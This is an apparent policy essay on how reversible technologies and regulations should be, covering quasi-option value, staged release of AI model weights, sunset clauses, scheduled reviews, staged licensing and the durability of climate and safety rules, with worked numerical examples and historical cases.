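The total loss from a mistake also depends on how long the mistake lasts. Suppose a mistake does 1 unit of damage a month. If people take two months to notice it and four more to fix it, and the repair costs 5 units, the total loss is 11 units. If they take five years to notice it and ten more to fix it, and the repair costs 50 units, the total is 230. Collingridge advised choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows in advance what a repair will cost, because abandoning them loses less.

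Collingridge wanted people to keep monitoring technologies after they became entrenched, but he expected this to be difficult. Electricity planners, for example, may build extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers then use the extra supply, which makes the forecast look correct. Experts can also be too dominant. His example was Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

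Genus and Stirling complain that later writers on "responsible innovation" neglect power and accountability. Many of these writers want researchers to reflect on their work and consult the public earlier. But the public may be consulted only on how to carry out a plan that companies and officials have already chosen. Genus and Stirling want the people affected to be able to challenge the choice itself.

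Collingridge did not solve this problem either, because he never explained how to decide who is affected or how weaker groups could influence a decision against powerful ones. He wanted interest groups to share power, each with a veto. Residents could then block a chemical plant that would be a mistake, but vetoes could also make correction harder, because the owner could refuse to close a plant already built. Genus and Stirling also admit that his preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which need fast and extensive change.

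### What the chance to learn is worth

Suppose a technology yields 10 in each of two periods, but has a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss of 60 in the second period instead. A government can allow it permanently, wait one period to learn whether it is dangerous, or allow it now and pay 5 to withdraw it if it proves dangerous:

| Choice | Total if safe (80%) | Total if dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
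|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy irreversibly | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Deploy, then withdraw if dangerous | 20 | 5 | 17 |

Irreversible deployment looks worthwhile if the only alternative is to do nothing. Waiting is better because it avoids an expected loss of 12 in the second period and gives up only 10 in the first. Reversible deployment is better still if people discover the danger in time and withdrawal costs less than 50.

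Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value", as the OECD explains. Here the information is worth 8. Without it, deploying in the second period would have an expected value of −4, so a government that had waited would never deploy.

The value of waiting depends on information about a technology's dangers arriving whether or not anyone uses it. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" and notes that the economists who introduced the concept of quasi-option value had assumed it. If people can discover the danger only by using the technology, waiting teaches them nothing and has no value, so even irreversible deployment is better.

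Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to delaying AI because, in his model, people are more likely to notice a harm when the technology is more widely adopted. Suppose the technology brings benefits of 10 a period and, if dangerous, does 60 of damage a period from the start. If nobody could learn whether it was dangerous, adoption would be worthwhile only when the chance of danger was below about 17 per cent. If full adoption reveals whether it is dangerous after one period and people can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to about 29 per cent. If they cannot stop, immediate full adoption is best only up to about 9 per cent.

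In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. They also find that faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". This works only if people can still withdraw a product after learning that it is harmful, and makers of leaded petrol and asbestos fought hard to keep theirs on the market.

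In the first example, if lobbying or technical problems prevent withdrawal with probability *q*, deploying first is worth 17 − 11*q*, which is more than waiting is worth unless *q* exceeds about 82 per cent. If the possible loss is 600 instead of 60, deploying first is worth 17 − 119*q*, and an 8 per cent chance of failing to withdraw is enough to make waiting better. Learning through use therefore suits moderate harms much better than catastrophes.

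The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a safety rule brings a net benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 20 per cent chance of instead causing a net loss of 60 in the second by blocking a valuable new medicine. If nobody can repeal the rule, adopting it now is worth 6 and waiting until the second period for more evidence is worth 8. If legislators can repeal it at a cost of 5, adopting it now is worth 17.

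Uncertainty is therefore a reason to make a rule easy to repeal, but not always a reason to postpone it. If a technology cannot be withdrawn once it is in use and a restriction is easy to lift, restricting it is the safer first step. If the technology is easy to withdraw and a restriction would be almost permanent, it may be safer to allow the technology and watch it closely.

### Releasing the weights of AI models

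A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can stop offering it within hours. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy that the developer cannot recall. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, usually for far less than it cost to train.

Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it and lets companies adapt it and keep their data private. If these benefits raise the yield in the earlier example from 10 to 12 a period, publishing immediately is worth 9.6. Running the model on the developer's servers for one period, and publishing the weights only if it proves safe, is worth 18.6. Immediate publication would be better only if an open model were worth more than 21 a period, over twice as much as one on the developer's servers.

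This comparison depends on the danger becoming apparent in the first period. Ordinary use may not show what a model can do once someone removes its safeguards, so the developer would also have to test modified versions. Delay achieves much less if an equally capable model is already available to download.

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text-generating model. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. By then two other researchers had built and published their own copy of the largest version. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. Staged release therefore works only while competitors cannot catch up and every early recipient keeps the weights secret.

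A developer can limit access to a model more easily if it keeps the weights private. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an attempt to learn about risks before wider deployment. The example shows that a company may choose to restrict a release, but not that it would always do so if a competitor were ahead.

### Four ways to make rules correctable

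Governments can plan for correction when they write a rule. The main instruments differ in what happens if legislators later fail to agree:

| Instrument | Result if nobody agrees on a change |
|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule expires on a set date |
| Scheduled review | The rule continues |
| Threshold agreed in advance | The rule changes automatically when a measurement reaches a set level |
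| Staged licensing | The technology stays at its current stage |

**Sunset clauses** let veto players, who can usually only block change, end a rule by refusing to renew it. This can remove protection that almost everyone wants. In July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme of security checks at chemical plants that terrorists might attack. One senator blocked quick approval in the Senate, and the programme lapsed days later.

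A sunset clause may also fail to make anyone reconsider the rule. The minister who spoke about motor cars in 1908 planned to renew the existing Act in a bill that extended many expiring laws at once. Many American states adopted sunset laws for their agencies from 1976, but about a dozen later repealed or suspended them, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. A sunset clause best suits an emergency power or an experiment whose lapse would do little harm.

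Scheduled reviews are safer for rules that protect people, because the protection stays in place while policymakers debate changes. IEMA's *UK climate policy* describes review clauses as "flexibility devices" that prompt policymakers to revise a policy without completely disrupting it. For example, the EU's 2003 law on trading emissions permits required a review that led to a revised law in 2009.

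Jordan and Moore (2022), in *The durability–flexibility dialectic*, traced 58 EU climate policy instruments adopted between 1992 and 2019, many of which had provisions of this kind. At the end of the period, 48 were still in force, including 24 of the 25 that mainly targeted greenhouse gases. Binding limits replaced the other one, a voluntary agreement with carmakers. Only 4 of the 7 renewable energy instruments survived.

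A policy can survive without achieving its aims. Jordan and Moore report that permit prices were too low for too long to cut emissions deeply, and that biofuels and other renewables supplied only 6.7 per cent of transport fuel in 2015, against a target of 10 per cent by 2020. They did not compare these policies with similar policies without reviews, so the figures cannot show how much the reviews helped.

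A review is most useful when someone can act on its findings. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, could respond by tightening limits without a new treaty. A review that no one can act on may become a formality. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson observes that formal assessments of technologies and their environmental effects have rarely guided decisions as intended and have often been reduced to procedural requirements.

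**Thresholds agreed in advance** let rules adjust to changing conditions without a new negotiation. Since 2019 the EU has automatically withheld some emissions permits from auction when more than 833 million are in circulation, and released extra permits when fewer than 400 million are. Permit prices have been consistently higher since reforms in 2018 strengthened this mechanism, but those reforms also made the total supply of permits shrink faster, so the mechanism does not explain the whole increase.

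Automatic penalties can also discourage delay. *Stability and climate policy?* (Rosenbloom, Meadowcroft and Cashore, 2018) describes an American law that would restrict dumping hazardous waste on land if officials missed their deadlines for new standards. Companies therefore had less to gain by holding up the standards in court. But penalties can backfire, as when American politicians let the government shut down during a budget dispute and then blame each other.

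An AI law might require stronger security once a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Agreeing on the test beforehand would make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result. The test could still become outdated, as limits on computing power can, and legislators can move a threshold, as Congress did for American banks in 2018.

**Staged licensing** allows a technology to reach more people only as evidence of its safety accumulates. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend two stages. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an AI system at once or must test it on a limited group. It then uses the test results to approve wider release or withdraw the system.

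They prefer this to taxing harm because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs. In the first example, a developer who had to pay for the whole loss of 60 would wait if it thought the chance of that loss was 20 per cent, but would deploy at once if it thought the chance was 5 per cent. Only a charge of more than 200 would make the more optimistic developer wait. A testing requirement works even if the regulator doesn't know how optimistic the developer is.

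The trial has to be large enough to reveal the danger. If the government tries the technology on 10 per cent of users, who cannot give it up afterwards, the trial is worth 7.8 when it always reveals any danger. That is almost as much as learning about the danger without anyone using the technology. The value falls to 0.6 if the trial has only a 10 per cent chance of revealing the danger, because a good result is then too weak as evidence to justify expansion.

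In a financial "sandbox", companies test products on a limited number of customers. Britain introduced sandboxes in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted them. Their popularity is not evidence that they protect anyone, since companies may like them for the official approval, which reassures investors.

California licenses driverless cars in stages, from trials with a human driver to paid rides without one. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, while its competitor Waymo kept operating. California could therefore stop one company without banning the technology. But officials said Cruise did not initially show them video of the dragging, and the company later admitted giving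 federal investigators a false report. A regulator that depends on companies for evidence may learn about problems too late.

### How hard should a policy be to reverse?

Later changes are not always improvements, because a new government may abandon a good policy to avoid its immediate costs. Levin, Cashore and colleagues therefore argue in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012) for climate policies that "constrain our future collective selves". They compare this to a smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, when she expects to crave them.

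"Overcoming the Tragedy of Super Wicked Problems" calls climate change "super wicked" because time is running out, the people trying to solve it also cause it, no central authority can impose a solution, and governments give too little weight to the future. Supporters of a failed health reform can try again 15 years later, but if climate policy fails, the climate continues to warm until the next attempt.

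Levin and colleagues ask three questions about a proposed policy: what would make it hard to reverse immediately, what would increase support for it over time, and what would extend it to more people. They consider immediate protection from repeal useful but not essential if support grows quickly. They are wary of "big bang" policies that demand change from everyone at once, because these usually fail to pass or provoke resistance that defeats them. They prefer a modest policy that creates its own supporters and then expands.

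Rosenbloom and colleagues accept much of this, and Cashore co-wrote both papers. But they want the general direction of policy to last while particular instruments remain adjustable. For example, a government might commit firmly to ending carbon emissions but change its subsidies as solar panels become cheaper. They warn that fixing the instruments too firmly can lock in a poor technology or let companies capture a policy.

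British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008 and used the revenue to cut other taxes. Rosenbloom and colleagues expected this design to make repeal difficult. The province stopped requiring the tax to be revenue-neutral in 2017 and abolished it for consumers in April 2025, but kept a charge on large industrial emitters. The consumer tax lasted almost 17 years, so the design may have delayed repeal, but it did not prevent it.

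Ontario's decision to stop burning coal lasted better. The government announced the policy in 2003 and emphasised the health benefits of cleaner air. Delaying some closures until other sources of power were ready helped it keep to its goal, and the last coal-fired station stopped burning coal in 2014. But the province also came to rely more on new gas-fired stations, which committed it to another fossil fuel.

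Jordan and Moore likewise conclude in *Durable by Design?* that the most durable and effective EU policies fixed some features and left others flexible. Deciding which to fix is difficult. A government can keep a goal for 2050 while weakening every measure that would achieve it, so a long-term goal also needs some duties that apply now.

This approach is easier for climate change than for AI, because scientists agree that emissions have to fall. People still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and whether to slow it down. Making independent testing and incident reporting durable would be reasonable, since both are useful under many views of the danger. A permanent limit on AI's abilities would need much stronger evidence.

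### The case against early regulation

Critics of early regulation argue that legislators who do not yet understand a technology will make mistakes that become entrenched. The research on American referendums supports part of this argument, since even policies that barely passed often lasted for decades. The first draft of the EU's AI Act also lacked specific rules for general-purpose models.

Early rules may also protect established companies. If compliance costs every developer $5 million, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but half of revenue for one with sales of $10 million. Exempting small companies reduces this problem but could also exempt one with a dangerous product.

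Even the prospect of regulation can discourage useful work. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. This is good evidence that inventors were affected, but it is less clear that patients were harmed, since some of the implants that were not developed might have been unsafe or unnecessary.

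The main reply is that leaving a technology unregulated can also entrench mistakes, as happened with leaded petrol. Increasing returns can also protect established companies without help from regulators. A government therefore has to compare the expected cost of correcting a bad rule with that of correcting a bad technology.

The critics' argument is strongest against detailed technical standards that companies would have to build into expensive equipment. It is much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which is easy to drop and produces information that would improve later decisions. It is also weak when a technology could do severe and irreversible harm before legislators could act.

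### When inertia protects safety rules

A successful safety rule can look unnecessary because the accidents it prevents do not happen. Suppose a rule costs $1 million a year and prevents a $500 million disaster that would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The rule is worth five times its cost. Yet if legislators repealed it, there would be about an 82 per cent chance of no disaster in the next 20 years, and they might well conclude that the repeal had been right.

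Some inertia is useful in such a case. Delaying a justified repeal by two years would waste 2, while mistakenly repealing the rule for two years would save 2 but add 10 in expected damage. Inertia is harmful if the rule costs much more than the damage it prevents, or if it blocks a safer product. Written rules need inertia more than the precautions built into aircraft and nuclear plants do, because a government can often suspend a rule quickly.

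American courts have provided this kind of protection by requiring agencies to justify repealing a rule as well as making one. In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with 1982 models. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981, arguing that most manufacturers would choose belts that people could detach. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the cancellation, partly because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone.

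The government issued a new rule the following year, and Congress later made airbags compulsory. The federal road safety agency estimates that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. Some manufacturers might have fitted them anyway, so not all of these lives can be credited to the court's decision. The EPA also lost its asbestos ban in 1991 because of the requirement that officials consider other options. This requirement protects good rules from hasty repeal, but it also slows the writing of new ones.
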